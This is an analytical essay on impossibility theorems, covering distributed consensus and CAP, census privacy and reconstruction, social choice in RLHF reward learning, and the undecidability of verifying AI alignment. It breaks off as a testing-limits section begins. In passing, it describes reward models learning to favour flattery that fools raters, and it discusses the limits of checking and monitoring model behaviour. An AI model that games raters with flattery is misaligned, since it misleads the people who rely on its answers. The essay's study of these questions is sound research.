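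The lack of a tool for large programs in everyday languages has a more ordinary explanation. In a short companion paper, Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko (2006) wrote that no earlier tool could handle more than 20,000 lines together with features such as nested loops and pointers (variables that hold memory addresses). Terminator could, partly because it passed the hardest step to an existing type of checker, which looks for paths to an error. Microsoft had developed a checker of this type for drivers only a few years earlier. Cook and colleagues credit the success of such checkers with renewing interest in termination.

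Cook's remark to Stix also makes a better story than a lack of suitable components, and Cook had a new tool to promote. But he was in a good position to know what his colleagues believed, and the other two accounts support him. The halting problem probably put off some programmers and students who took "no method works for every program" to mean "no method works". It probably explains much less of the wait for a practical tool, and the same is probably true of von Neumann's proof and the long silence on hidden variables.

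## Two comparison cases: distributed databases and published statistics

Engineers who build distributed databases name the theorems that limit their systems, as did the statisticians who planned the 2020 US census. Builders of program checkers rarely name Rice's theorem when they explain their designs, so the database and census documents give more direct evidence of what a theorem led people to do.

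### Agreement when a machine may crash

Banks and online shops keep copies of their data on several machines, so that one failure doesn't stop the service. The machines have to agree on the order of updates, or the copies will drift apart. In the simplest version of this problem, known as consensus, each machine starts with a 0 or a 1, and a protocol has to meet three conditions:

- Every machine that doesn't crash eventually decides on a value (termination).
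- No two machines decide on different values (agreement).
- The value they decide on is one that some machine started with (validity).

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus in a fully asynchronous system if even one machine may crash. In such a system, messages can take any length of time to arrive and the machines have no clocks, so a machine can't tell whether another has crashed or is only slow. According to The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008), the result settled a dispute that had lasted five to ten years.

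In the proof, a state is open if the machines could still choose either value. The first step is to show that some starting state is open. If all the machines start with the same value, they must choose that value. Suppose no starting state is open, and we change the starting values from 0 to 1 one machine at a time. At some point, changing a single machine's value flips the outcome. But if that machine crashes before it sends anything, the others can't tell the two starting states apart, so they must choose the same value in both.

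The next step shows that the machines can receive any waiting message, m, and remain in an open state, if other messages arrive first in a suitable order. Otherwise there would be an open state where receiving m immediately fixes one outcome, while receiving some other message k and then m fixes the opposite one. If m and k go to different machines, their order makes no difference, so the outcomes can't be opposite. If they go to the same machine, suppose it stays silent for a while. The others have to decide without it, because it may have crashed. But when it resumes, receiving m must still lead to one outcome, and receiving k and then m to the other, so the others' decision would be wrong in one of the two cases.

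An unlucky order of messages can repeat this step forever and keep the state open, even though every message arrives and no machine crashes. Like Rice's theorem, this is a worst-case result.

### Timeouts and random delays

Each of the main ways around the impossibility result changes one of its conditions. In 1983 Michael Ben-Or gave up determinism by letting machines toss coins, which makes the chance of running forever zero. In 1988 Cynthia Dwork, Nancy Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer weakened asynchrony to partial synchrony, in which message delays eventually stay below some limit, though nobody knows when this will start. Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg added failure detectors, which tell each machine which others seem to have crashed. The detectors can be wrong for a long time, provided they eventually stop suspecting some working machine.

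Paxos, a protocol Leslie Lamport devised in the late 1980s, keeps agreement under all conditions but does not guarantee termination. A leader proposes a value and needs a majority of the machines to accept it. Any two majorities share at least one machine, so a later leader will learn of any value a majority has already accepted. But two machines trying to lead can keep interrupting each other. Lamport wrote in *Paxos Made Simple* (2001) that, because of the theorem, a reliable way to elect a leader "must use either randomness or real time". Raft, a 2014 protocol that many newer databases use, relies on both. A machine that stops hearing from the leader waits for a random time, such as 150 to 300 milliseconds, before it stands for election, so one machine usually gets a head start.

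Google engineer Mike Burrows also cites the theorem in his 2006 paper on Chubby, a service that coordinates Google's other systems. He explains that Paxos needs clocks to make progress and that using them "overcomes the impossibility result of Fischer et al." Google's site reliability handbook also cites the result and recommends random delays between attempts.

Engineers used timeouts long before the 1985 theorem, but it probably gave them a clearer idea of what a timeout should be allowed to affect. A badly timed delay can make machines disagree in three-phase commit, a protocol from the early 1980s, but can only make them wait in Paxos. Designers might have made this distinction anyway, since a bank minds a wrong balance more than a slow one, but their own documents make this a good example of the theorem redirecting design.

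Lamport has said that he found Paxos by accident. Colleagues were building a file system that was supposed to stay consistent through crashes and keep working as long as a majority of its machines did. He thought this was impossible and tried to prove it, but the proof failed and the attempt led him to the protocol.

### CAP and the choice between consistency and availability

The CAP theorem is better known among people who buy databases. Eric Brewer, a computer scientist who had founded a search company, presented it as a conjecture in 2000, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved a version in 2002. In the theorem, consistency means the system behaves as if there were only one copy of the data, so every read reflects the latest completed write. Availability means every working machine eventually answers every request. A partition is a network failure that stops some machines from reaching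 others.

The proof needs only two machines and a broken link between them. A customer changes an address on the first machine, and a clerk then looks it up on the second. If the second machine answers, it gives the old address, which violates consistency. If it waits for the link to be restored, it may never answer, which violates availability.

Amazon chose availability for Dynamo, the database behind its shopping carts, because it wanted customers to be able to add items even during a failure. If two copies of a cart diverge, Dynamo keeps both and the shop merges them later, which sometimes brings back an item the customer had deleted. In one 24-hour period, 99.94% of requests found only one version.

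Dynamo also lets engineers adjust the trade-off. With three copies of the data, they can require two to confirm each write and two to answer each read. The two sets then overlap, so a read normally reaches a copy with the latest write. If engineers require only one copy for each write and one for each read, the database is faster and survives more failures, but a read is more likely to return old data.

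It is less clear that CAP caused this design. The 2007 Dynamo paper treats the conflict as well known and credits it to "very early replicated database works" from 1979 and 1984. Brewer complained in 2012 that supporters of newer databases had used his theorem to argue against traditional ones, but using the theorem to justify a design doesn't show that it led to the design. CAP's effect on what developers disclose about their databases is easier to show. The documentation of Cassandra, a database partly modelled on Dynamo, states that it "chooses Availability and Partition Tolerance from the CAP guarantees".

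That sentence repeats a popular slogan, that a designer can have any two of the three properties. In *CAP Twelve Years Later* (2012), Brewer called this slogan "always misleading". Designers can't rule out partitions, and they don't have to give up consistency or availability while the network works. He advised them to design the system to limit some operations during a partition and repair the damage afterwards. For example, a cash machine that loses its connection can still allow small withdrawals, and the bank can settle any overdraft later.

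Google designed Spanner, which it described in 2012, to put consistency ahead of availability so that programmers wouldn't have to cope with inconsistent data. It combines Paxos with atomic clocks and satellite receivers, and machines cut off from the majority stop accepting writes. Brewer, by then at Google, wrote in 2017 that users could treat Spanner as both consistent and available, although it technically isn't, because it was up more than 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Network failures caused less than a tenth of its incidents.

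In 2015 Martin Kleppmann, a researcher who wrote a standard book on data systems, asked engineers to stop labelling databases CP or AP. Many databases are neither consistent nor available as the theorem defines those terms. Suppose a database sends all writes to one leader and lets people read from copies that lag behind it. It isn't available, because a customer who can't reach the leader can't write, and it isn't consistent, because the copies can be out of date. The theorem's definition of availability is also odd, since an answer that takes a year would satisfy it. Kleppmann proposed comparing databases by how much network delay slows each operation, which matters even when there is no partition.

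His objection is fair, but vendors' labels did give testers a claim to check. Starting in 2013, Kyle Kingsbury's Jepsen project deliberately cut the network between a database's machines and counted what was lost. In one early test, the database Redis lost 56% of the writes it had confirmed. Several companies have corrected their software or manuals after a Jepsen report.

### Rebuilding records from statistics

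A statistical agency, by contrast, has to publish facts about a population without exposing any person in it. Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and a new colleague, Dev, each answer a confidential survey about whether they are looking for another job. There are 16 possible sets of answers. The agency publishes only totals for groups of two or more people.

| Group | Number who said yes | Sets of answers still possible |
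|---|---|---|
| All four | 2 | 6 |
| Ana and Ben | 1 | 4 |
| Ben and Chloe | 1 | 2 |
| Ana, Ben and Chloe | 2 | 1 |

Their manager can now work out that Ana and Chloe said yes. If each total could have been off by one in either direction, 13 of the 16 sets would still be possible.

Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, proved that small errors in published totals don't protect individual records once enough totals are published. Suppose each person's record is 0 or 1, and an attacker has a total for every possible group, each wrong by at most E. The attacker looks for any set of records that fits all the totals to within E. At least one exists, because the true records fit. The people whose true record is 1 but whose record in the attacker's set is 0 form one of these groups. Its true total is its size, and its total in the attacker's set is 0. Both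 are within E of the published total, so the group has at most 2E people. The same bound applies to people whose true record is 0 but whose record in the attacker's set is 1, so the attacker gets at most 4E records wrong. With 10,000 people and errors of up to 100, that is at most 4% of the records.

Nobody publishes a total for every possible group, so the main result concerns an attack that a computer can carry out. If the errors in the totals are much smaller than the square root of the number of people, the totals for a manageable number of randomly chosen groups are enough to rebuild nearly all the records. An agency that wants to prevent this has to publish fewer figures or make them less accurate.

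### Differential privacy

A second impossibility result affected what privacy researchers asked for. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should reveal nothing about a person that couldn't be learned without it. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) showed that no useful database can meet this demand, because of what an attacker may already know. If a neighbour knows that Ana earns twice the local average, publishing that average reveals her salary to the neighbour, even if she never took part in the survey.

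Differential privacy, which Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, is a weaker requirement. Changing one person's record must not make any result an agency could publish more than e^ε times as likely. This limit is a factor of about 1.1 when ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 when ε = 1.

To protect a count, an agency can add random noise with an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 1, the average error is about one person. But privacy losses add up across counts that could include the same person. If an agency publishes 100 such counts and divides a total ε of 1 equally among them, each count gets 0.01 and has an average error of 100. Officials therefore treat ε as a budget and have to decide which statistics to use it on.

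### The 2020 census

Federal law forbids the US Census Bureau to publish data that identifies anyone. In 2010 the bureau protected some households by swapping their records with those of similar households elsewhere, and it assumed that it could safely publish very detailed totals for small areas. Its chief scientist, John Abowd, later led a team that tested this assumption. Using only published tables, the team reconstructed a record of the block, sex, age, race and ethnicity of each of the 309 million people in the census.

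The Bureau reported in 2019 that 46% of the rebuilt records exactly matched a real one, and that 71% did if the age could be off by a year. When the team compared the records with commercial databases, it attached names to 138 million of them. The names were right for 52 million, or 17% of the population.

In 2018, Abowd gave a talk titled "Staring-Down the Database Reconstruction Theorem", and the Bureau announced that it would use differential privacy in the 2020 census. According to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), officials also cited faster computers and easier access to voter lists and commercial data as reasons for the change. The Bureau left each state's total population exact and added noise to the detailed figures used to draw voting districts.

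Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper of the University of Minnesota objected that the experiment lacked a control group. In their simulation, guessing would have produced most of the Bureau's matches. This is a serious criticism of the 46% figure, because on a crowded block almost any common combination of age and sex belongs to somebody. Abowd and colleagues responded in 2023 with a stricter test, showing that an attacker using 34 published tables could verify that every record was right in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people. Guessing would usually fail for the 3.4 million people in those blocks who differed from most of their neighbours in race or ethnicity, but the attack got their answers right 95% of the time.

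Other users cared more about accuracy, and early versions alarmed many of them. Alabama sued to block the method, but the case was later dropped and states drew their maps from the noisy figures. One block in Chicago that consists entirely of river had 14 residents in the published data. Between April and June 2021, the Bureau raised its total privacy-loss budget for the redistricting data from 12.2 to 19.61, of which 17.14 was for data about people. Taken alone, an ε of 17.14 allows a factor of about 28 million, which is a very weak guarantee. In the Bureau's tests the system still resisted reconstruction, so its practical protection was better than the formal limit.

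There is a strong case that the theorem changed this design. The Bureau had published detailed block tables for decades without trying to rebuild the records from them, and its staff cited the theorem when they explained why they now had to try. The Bureau still needed the experiment to find out how much of the 2010 census was at risk.

### The ban on noise

On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, banned the method. Its *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) orders that "Noise infusion shall not be used for any statistical product." The Bureau should instead prefer coarsening, which means publishing less detail, such as by rounding or using wider age groups, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers swapping, so the Bureau can't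 return to its 2010 method.

The order gave no reason for the change, but according to the state budget office (North Carolina OSBM, 2026), Bureau officials have since said that noise erodes trust because it is hard to explain. They also described a trade-off between accuracy, confidentiality and detail, and called the balance a policy choice. This trade-off is close to what Dinur and Nissim proved. The department has picked a different condition to give up, and the theorem can't show that it picked wrongly. But the theorem covers errors from any source, so light rounding of the same huge set of tables would leave many records open to reconstruction.

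Data users expect to lose a lot of detail. PAA's *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), issued jointly by five of their organisations, predicts less privacy, less usable data, or both. Abowd told NPR that most political mapmakers would probably find coarsened redistricting data unusable. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, write that the order moves the Bureau closer to its 1980 census standards, which its own simulated attacks had shown to be insufficient. By August, officials conceded that they would have to stop publishing some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). One official pointed out that small groups are the hardest to protect and suffer most from the protections.

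On 29 October, the Bureau released its first figures under the new policy from the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey of households (Census State Data Centers, 2026). It expects to change the survey's methods gradually, finishing by 2029, and to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027. A new administration could revoke the order before that census.

### A quantity to tune and a failure to show

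In both fields, engineers could manage the tradeoff described by the theorem by adjusting a setting. They can lengthen a timeout, require one more copy to confirm a write, or raise the privacy parameter ε, and then measure the downside of each change. Arrow's and Rice's theorems have no such setting.

The fairness results also have a quantity to tune, since an auditor can choose how large a gap to allow, so having one isn't enough by itself. The risk scores ProPublica examined in Broward County failed by one standard and passed by another, and both standards had defenders. But nobody defends a database that loses a confirmed order, or a census table that reveals a neighbour's race. Kingsbury and Abowd could each produce such a failure on demand, which made it hard for the people responsible to treat the theorem as somebody else's problem.

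These advantages didn't protect the census method from politics. An engineer who sets a timeout badly hears about it from customers within days. By contrast, most people will never know whether somebody has rebuilt their census record, but they can see when the published figures put 14 residents in a river.

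## Impossibility results about learning and combining human values

AI developers also collect judgements from many people, but they want to turn them into one standard of behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they have a language model write two answers to the same prompt and ask a person, called a rater, which is better. They use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score. They then train the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

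Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the formula predicts that a share 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))) of raters will prefer A. The predicted share is 50% when the rewards are equal and two thirds when A's reward is 0.69 higher. The formula treats disagreement as random error around one shared opinion. But raters may disagree because they want different things, in which case the reward model is an aggregation rule.

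### Three groups of raters

Suppose a user asks a model whether a controversial law is a good idea. The model can give an opinion, set out both sides, or decline to answer. Three groups of raters, equal in size, rank these responses.

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opinion | Both sides | Decline |
| 2 | Both sides | Decline | Opinion |
| 3 | Decline | Opinion | Both sides |

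Two thirds of raters prefer giving an opinion to presenting both sides, two thirds prefer presenting both sides to declining to answer, and two thirds prefer declining to giving an opinion. This is the same cycle that Ana, Ben and Chloe produced. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use these proportions in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* to show that no set of rewards fits them. Each answer would need a reward 0.69 higher than the one it beats, so over the full cycle the opinion would need a reward 2.08 higher than its own. The best compromise gives all three answers the same reward, as if raters were indifferent.

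Now suppose the groups make up 40%, 30% and 30% of raters. Then 70% of raters prefer giving an opinion to presenting both sides, 70% prefer presenting both sides to declining, and 60% prefer declining to giving an opinion. The best-fitting rewards are 0.134 for giving an opinion, 0 for presenting both sides and −0.134 for declining. These rewards predict that 57% of raters prefer giving an opinion to declining, but only 40% do.

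Further training can magnify this error. In the standard theory, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), where β measures how hard the developer pushes for reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the three answers start out equally likely and β is 10, the trained model gives an opinion 75% of the time and declines only 5% of the time.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), explains this ranking. With enough data and a separate reward for each answer, the best fit makes each answer's average predicted win rate equal its real one. The rewards therefore rank answers by their Borda scores. In this example, giving an opinion wins 55% of its comparisons on average, presenting both sides wins 50%, and declining wins 45%.

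Standard training therefore gives up Arrow's independence condition, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) also points out. If raters had never seen the both-sides answer, refusing would have had a higher reward than giving an opinion. Adding an answer can also change the winner. Suppose the model writes a second, reworded refusal, and raters split evenly between the two refusals. The average win rates become 57% for the both-sides answer, 50% for the opinion and 47% for each refusal, so the both-sides answer moves into first place although no rater has changed their mind. Language models produce reworded answers all the time. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but someone must still decide how to measure similarity.

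They also report that many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair and discard the percentages as noise. Discarding them changes the voting rule. In the example, 70%, 70% and 60% become three identical wins, so the answers tie.

### From Arrow's theorem to RLHF

Mishra's *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) gave an early formal statement of the problem. Mishra concludes from Arrow's theorem that no single voting rule is right for combining raters' preferences democratically. In the paper's example, majority preferences across three groups of 30%, 45% and 25% form a cycle, but Mishra uses the example only to show that two voting rules pick different winners.

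Mishra's bolder claim relies on a 1970 theorem by the economist Amartya Sen. Sen proved that no rule can accept every combination of preferences, respect unanimous preferences, and let at least two people each decide a private matter. Suppose a model can say that a political party is fascist, that it isn't, or that the question is complicated. Rater A ranks these "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and rater B ranks them "fascist", "not fascist", "complicated". If A may decide between "complicated" and "fascist", that rules out "fascist". If B may decide between "not fascist" and "complicated", that rules out "complicated". But both raters prefer "fascist" to "not fascist", which rules out the only answer left. (Mishra gives B a different ranking, under which "not fascist" meets every condition, so the printed example doesn't show the conflict.)

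Mishra infers that RLHF can't align a model with everybody, and that any model trained this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect. Sen's theorem doesn't prove this. It shows only that for some combinations of preferences, no rule satisfies all the theorem's conditions. It also assumes one outcome for everyone, whereas a chatbot can answer different users differently. Mishra recommends a similar approach, with models aimed at particular groups, and also asks developers to publish their voting rules.

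Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, treat Arrow's theorem as a reason to choose a rule openly. They think independence of irrelevant alternatives is the condition to weaken. In one of their proposals, several raters rank the answers to each prompt, and a stated rule combines the rankings before anyone trains the reward model. They also warn that raters may misreport their scores to sway the result. If three people score an answer 3, 6 and 6, the first can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0, but the median stays at 6. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, designed training formulas that match different voting rules, so a developer could change the rule by changing the formula.

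Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig object that the analogy with elections is loose. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) summarises their point, an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a model can write a vast range of related answers and keeps changing as developers collect data.

Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, addresses part of this objection by assuming that developers see only a sample of people's opinions on a sample of issues. Qiu proves that if each issue has at least three options and any combination of decisions is allowed, no method can reliably respect unanimous preferences, satisfy independence, and reach a definite order wherever opinion isn't evenly split, all at once. Standard training again does not satisfy independence.

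The impossibility can disappear if decisions constrain each other. In Qiu's example, a jury may not punish a $5,000 burglary more harshly than a $50,000 one. Ranking a lighter sentence higher for the smaller burglary never breaks this rule, but ranking a harsher one higher might. Qiu shows that the impossibility depends on whether swaps in a ranking that are always allowed can form a loop. They can't here, because the only swaps always allowed for the smaller burglary are those that move a lighter sentence up.

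Qiu also gives a positive result for issues with two options. With a large enough sample, the permitted set of decisions that agrees with the most sampled votes will be close to the best one for the whole population. If each issue is a comparison between two answers, and only consistent rankings are permitted, this amounts to Kemeny's method, which resolves a cycle of majority preferences by overruling at least one majority.

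### When every rater agrees

A real reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen, so it can't store a separate number for each answer, and it can violate even unanimity as a result. As a crude example, suppose raters usually prefer longer answers, and a reward model scores answers only by their length, with longer answers scoring higher. If every rater prefers one short answer to a long, rambling one, the model will still score the rambling one higher.

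Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that something like this can happen to any reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features, fitted in the usual way, even when each rater's own preferences follow a weighted sum of the same features. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extended the result to polynomials of any fixed degree, using only three raters, and to simple neural networks of any fixed width. It also presented a reweighted version of the Bradley–Terry formula that restores unanimity.

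These are worst-case results, so they don't show how often a deployed reward model's ranking contradicts all its raters. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a measure of how far a dataset is from satisfying such conditions. The method searches for the smallest corrections to individual answers' scores that would satisfy them.

### How often preferences cycle

A reward model can agree with every majority only if the majority preferences contain no cycle, as Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. In a simulation with three answers, about 6% of the possible ways to divide raters among the six rankings produced a cycle. With at least three raters, the chance of a cycle somewhere approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. (Dong and colleagues describe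 it as growing with the number of raters, which is a misreading.)

The theorem assumes that each rater draws a ranking at random and that no answer is overwhelmingly more popular than the others, but real raters often agree that an answer is wrong or rude. A cycle among bad answers also does little harm if a better answer exists. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three answers form a cycle, but 51% to 53% of raters prefer a fourth answer to each of them.

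Dong and colleagues add that whether a reward model faces a cycle depends on which answers it can distinguish. If it can't distinguish setting out both sides from declining, the cycle in the example disappears, but the two answers must have the same reward. They tested this on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot answers. As the reward model used more features, it lost less from treating different answers as the same and more from inconsistent preferences. The total loss was often lowest at a medium number of features, so they argue that a more detailed model can be worse. This is doubtful, because a reward model can ignore extra features, so adding them can't make the best possible fit worse. The result may come from how they fitted the rewards.

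### Training towards an equilibrium

Nash learning from human feedback, a method proposed by researchers at Google DeepMind in 2023, does not need to score each answer with a single number. Two versions of a model compete to write the answer that raters would prefer. Training aims for an equilibrium, where neither version can do better by changing its behaviour. With groups of 40%, 30% and 30%, the equilibrium is to give an opinion 40% of the time, present both sides 20% of the time and decline 40% of the time. If one answer beats all the others, the model always gives that answer.

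This is much like Ana and Ben's coin toss. Liu and colleagues say it preserves minority preferences. That seems overstated, since all users, including those in the minority, get the answer they like only by luck.

Equilibrium training has a stronger justification when raters' strength of feeling is unknown. Suppose 60% of raters slightly prefer one answer and 40% find it insulting. The counts would be the same if the 60% cared a lot and the 40% hardly at all. Paul Gölz and colleagues proved a limit, described by Halpern and colleagues, on how much satisfaction can be lost as a result. Suppose raters value answers between 0 and 1, and choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 with odds of e^η to 1. For large η, the best policy could satisfy people at most about η/2 times as well as equilibrium training does. No method that sees one comparison per rater can guarantee better. Reward-based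 training without a penalty for drift can do about twice as badly or worse. Under some assumptions, asking each rater for two comparisons reveals the types of rater and how common they are.

Equilibrium training still has faults as a voting rule. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026) compares it with direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. It finds violations of two conditions, which roughly require that an answer not lose out when a rater ranks it higher or when a new rater who likes it best joins. The paper recommends more humility about how well the two methods capture people's preferences, though it doesn't call either one misconceived.

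### Separating what people want from their mistakes

All these methods assume that people's choices show what they want, apart from random slips. Without some such assumption, people's behaviour is not enough to identify what they want.

 

Suppose Dev says he wants to save money but buys an expensive lunch every day. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair: a reward, which states what the person wants, and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour. Even if an observer knows exactly what Dev would do in every situation, several odd pairs fit:

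- Dev wants to do exactly what he does, and he is perfectly rational.
- Dev wants nothing, and his planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
- Dev wants to avoid everything he does, and he always makes the worst possible choice.

Any reward fits the observed behaviour, because a planner could produce that behaviour while ignoring the reward. When the right reward is unknown, acting cautiously can't protect an assistant either. Whatever it does, some possible reward makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst shortfall any behaviour could produce.

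Preferring simple explanations, an obvious response here as with the no-free-lunch theorems, doesn't rule out the odd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and its reward. Running the planner on its reward produces the behaviour, so describing the behaviour can't take a much longer program than describing any pair that explains it. Each odd pair needs only a few more lines of code than the behaviour. The odd pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

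A sensible account of Dev is probably longer, because it has to include when his will is weak and how weak it is. The paper calls this step a conjecture and supports it with examples. In one, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay, and the change differs between wine and chocolate. Like other arguments from program length, this one assumes a reasonable programming language.

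A further argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse both the reward and the planner in the correct account, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. A preference for simplicity therefore isn't enough to distinguish what Dev wants from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about goals or rationality that observation can't supply. They argue that people must share some of these, because people often agree about who is being irrational. Each method for inferring goals is limited by the accuracy of its assumption about human error. A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning they usually choose the better option and make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. Owain Evans and colleagues instead modelled particular errors, such as inconsistency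 over time, and inferred people's goals and errors together. Another approach, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first try, starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit someone who makes systematic mistakes.

RLHF already makes such an assumption, because it uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which models a rater's choice between two answers as noisily rational. If raters consistently fall for flattery, the reward model will learn to score flattery as something they want, and more comparisons of the same kind will reinforce the error. A different kind of evidence could help, such as raters' judgments after they have checked the facts.

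### What developers did

OpenAI acknowledged disagreement among raters more than a year before Mishra's paper. In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it reported that raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. It also said that no system could match everyone's preferences at once, and that following the average rater might be wrong where raters disagree. To save money, it had only one rater judge most comparisons.

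Anthropic tried a different approach in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the results. They favoured principles with support in every main opinion group over those with only an overall majority. Conitzer and colleagues cite this as a more principled way to choose a model's rules. But the scoring method came from Polis, an existing platform for public consultation, so the theorems about RLHF probably had little influence on it.

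OpenAI first published its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, in 2024. It ranked OpenAI's instructions above those of developers who build on its models, and developers' instructions above users'. In Arrow's terms this is a chain of dictators, each deciding whatever those above leave open. Safety, the law and the needs of paying customers explain this order without any theorem. The Spec also let users settle many matters of taste, which avoids the conflict in Sen's theorem. In 2025 OpenAI compared the Spec with the views of about 1,000 people and changed some passages.

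DPO spread because it is simpler and more stable than RLHF. Nash learning is a better candidate for a method that impossibility results redirected, because it was designed to represent preferences that no single reward can express. Several later research methods build on it, but there is little public evidence that a major developer has adopted it for a released model in order to handle cyclic preferences.

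The theorems don't seem to have changed what developers disclose either. Mishra complained in 2023 that OpenAI's published documentation didn't state a voting rule. In October 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* still described the choice of which condition to give up as "usually left implicit".

Critics of alignment research have made more use of the theorems. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites social-choice results in arguing that human values don't define a single target for AI. The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling have proposed aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process, which wouldn't require everyone to share values. Großmann finds this more plausible but replies that people must then agree on what makes a process fair. People can sometimes agree on that while disagreeing about much else, as Debian's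 members did when they adopted their voting rule.

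## Impossibility results about guaranteeing a model's behaviour

Even if people agreed on how an AI system should behave, its developers would still need to find out whether it always behaves that way. Several theorems limit what they can learn by analysing or testing the system. Other theorems concern the tendency of language models to make up facts, which testers have measured well enough for us to compare the proofs with real models.

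### Deciding whether a system is aligned

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will harm people. The proof uses the construction behind Rice's theorem, with harm as the property.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply Rice's theorem to alignment in general. They assume there is a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and approves or rejects the pair. A system is aligned if the judge approves its output for every input. Because some systems are aligned and others are not, Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can correctly decide whether each system is aligned.

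They reply that developers can avoid having to check arbitrary systems by starting with parts proved to have some property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Their main example is halting. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations, so it always stops, even if someone adds more layers. If every input is L bits long, a checker can run the network on all 2^L inputs and show each output to the judge, which makes alignment decidable.

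Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that restricting the class of programs can't help with a superintelligent machine, because such a machine would use a language that can express any computation and take the state of the world as its input. But a program in such a language can still be easy to analyse. Their argument is stronger for a system that runs whatever code people give it, because its behaviour then depends on an arbitrary program. Even then, a time limit on the code and a size limit on the input would make the question decidable.

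### Whether the reply covers trained networks

The part about halting does cover language models. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the software around it stops it after a fixed number of tokens. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) also notes that deployed models with limited context and numerical precision fall outside Rice's theorem. They would need these limits anyway because of cost, much as the Linux kernel would need a limit on running time.

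Melo and colleagues warn that an agent can lose the guarantee because it calls a model again and again. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that even a network four units wide can carry out any computation if it repeatedly receives its own output. The construction stores a program's memory in the digits of a few numbers, so it needs unlimited precision, which no real chip has. Melo and colleagues propose restoring the guarantee by capping the total number of steps, or by designing the system so that it must reach a final state it can't leave.

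The rest of the reply helps much less. Melo and colleagues suggest 2^80 as a tractable limit on the work a check may take. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows more than 2^80 different five-token prompts. A checker can save work by dividing the inputs into regions where the network behaves like a simple linear formula, but the number of regions can also grow exponentially.

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether any permitted input leads to an output of a specified kind, even for networks with one layer. No known method answers this question quickly in every case, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proposes the word "unverifiability" to cover both undecidable questions and questions like this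 one, which can be answered but may take too long.

Building a network from verified parts can guarantee that it halts, since it halts if every layer does, but the same approach doesn't work for alignment because a single multiplication is neither aligned nor misaligned. Alignment depends on how billions of operations work together, which is determined by training. Melo and colleagues give one construction that guarantees alignment, in which a judge inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a safe one. This works with any model that halts, but only if the judge is never wrong, and writing such a judge is most of the difficulty. They leave applying their method to language models for future work.

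Rice's theorem doesn't rule out building aligned systems. For trained networks, though, the check proposed to replace the impossible one would take too long.

### What testing can establish

Developers mostly test their models instead of proving things about them. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a limit on such tests under three assumptions:

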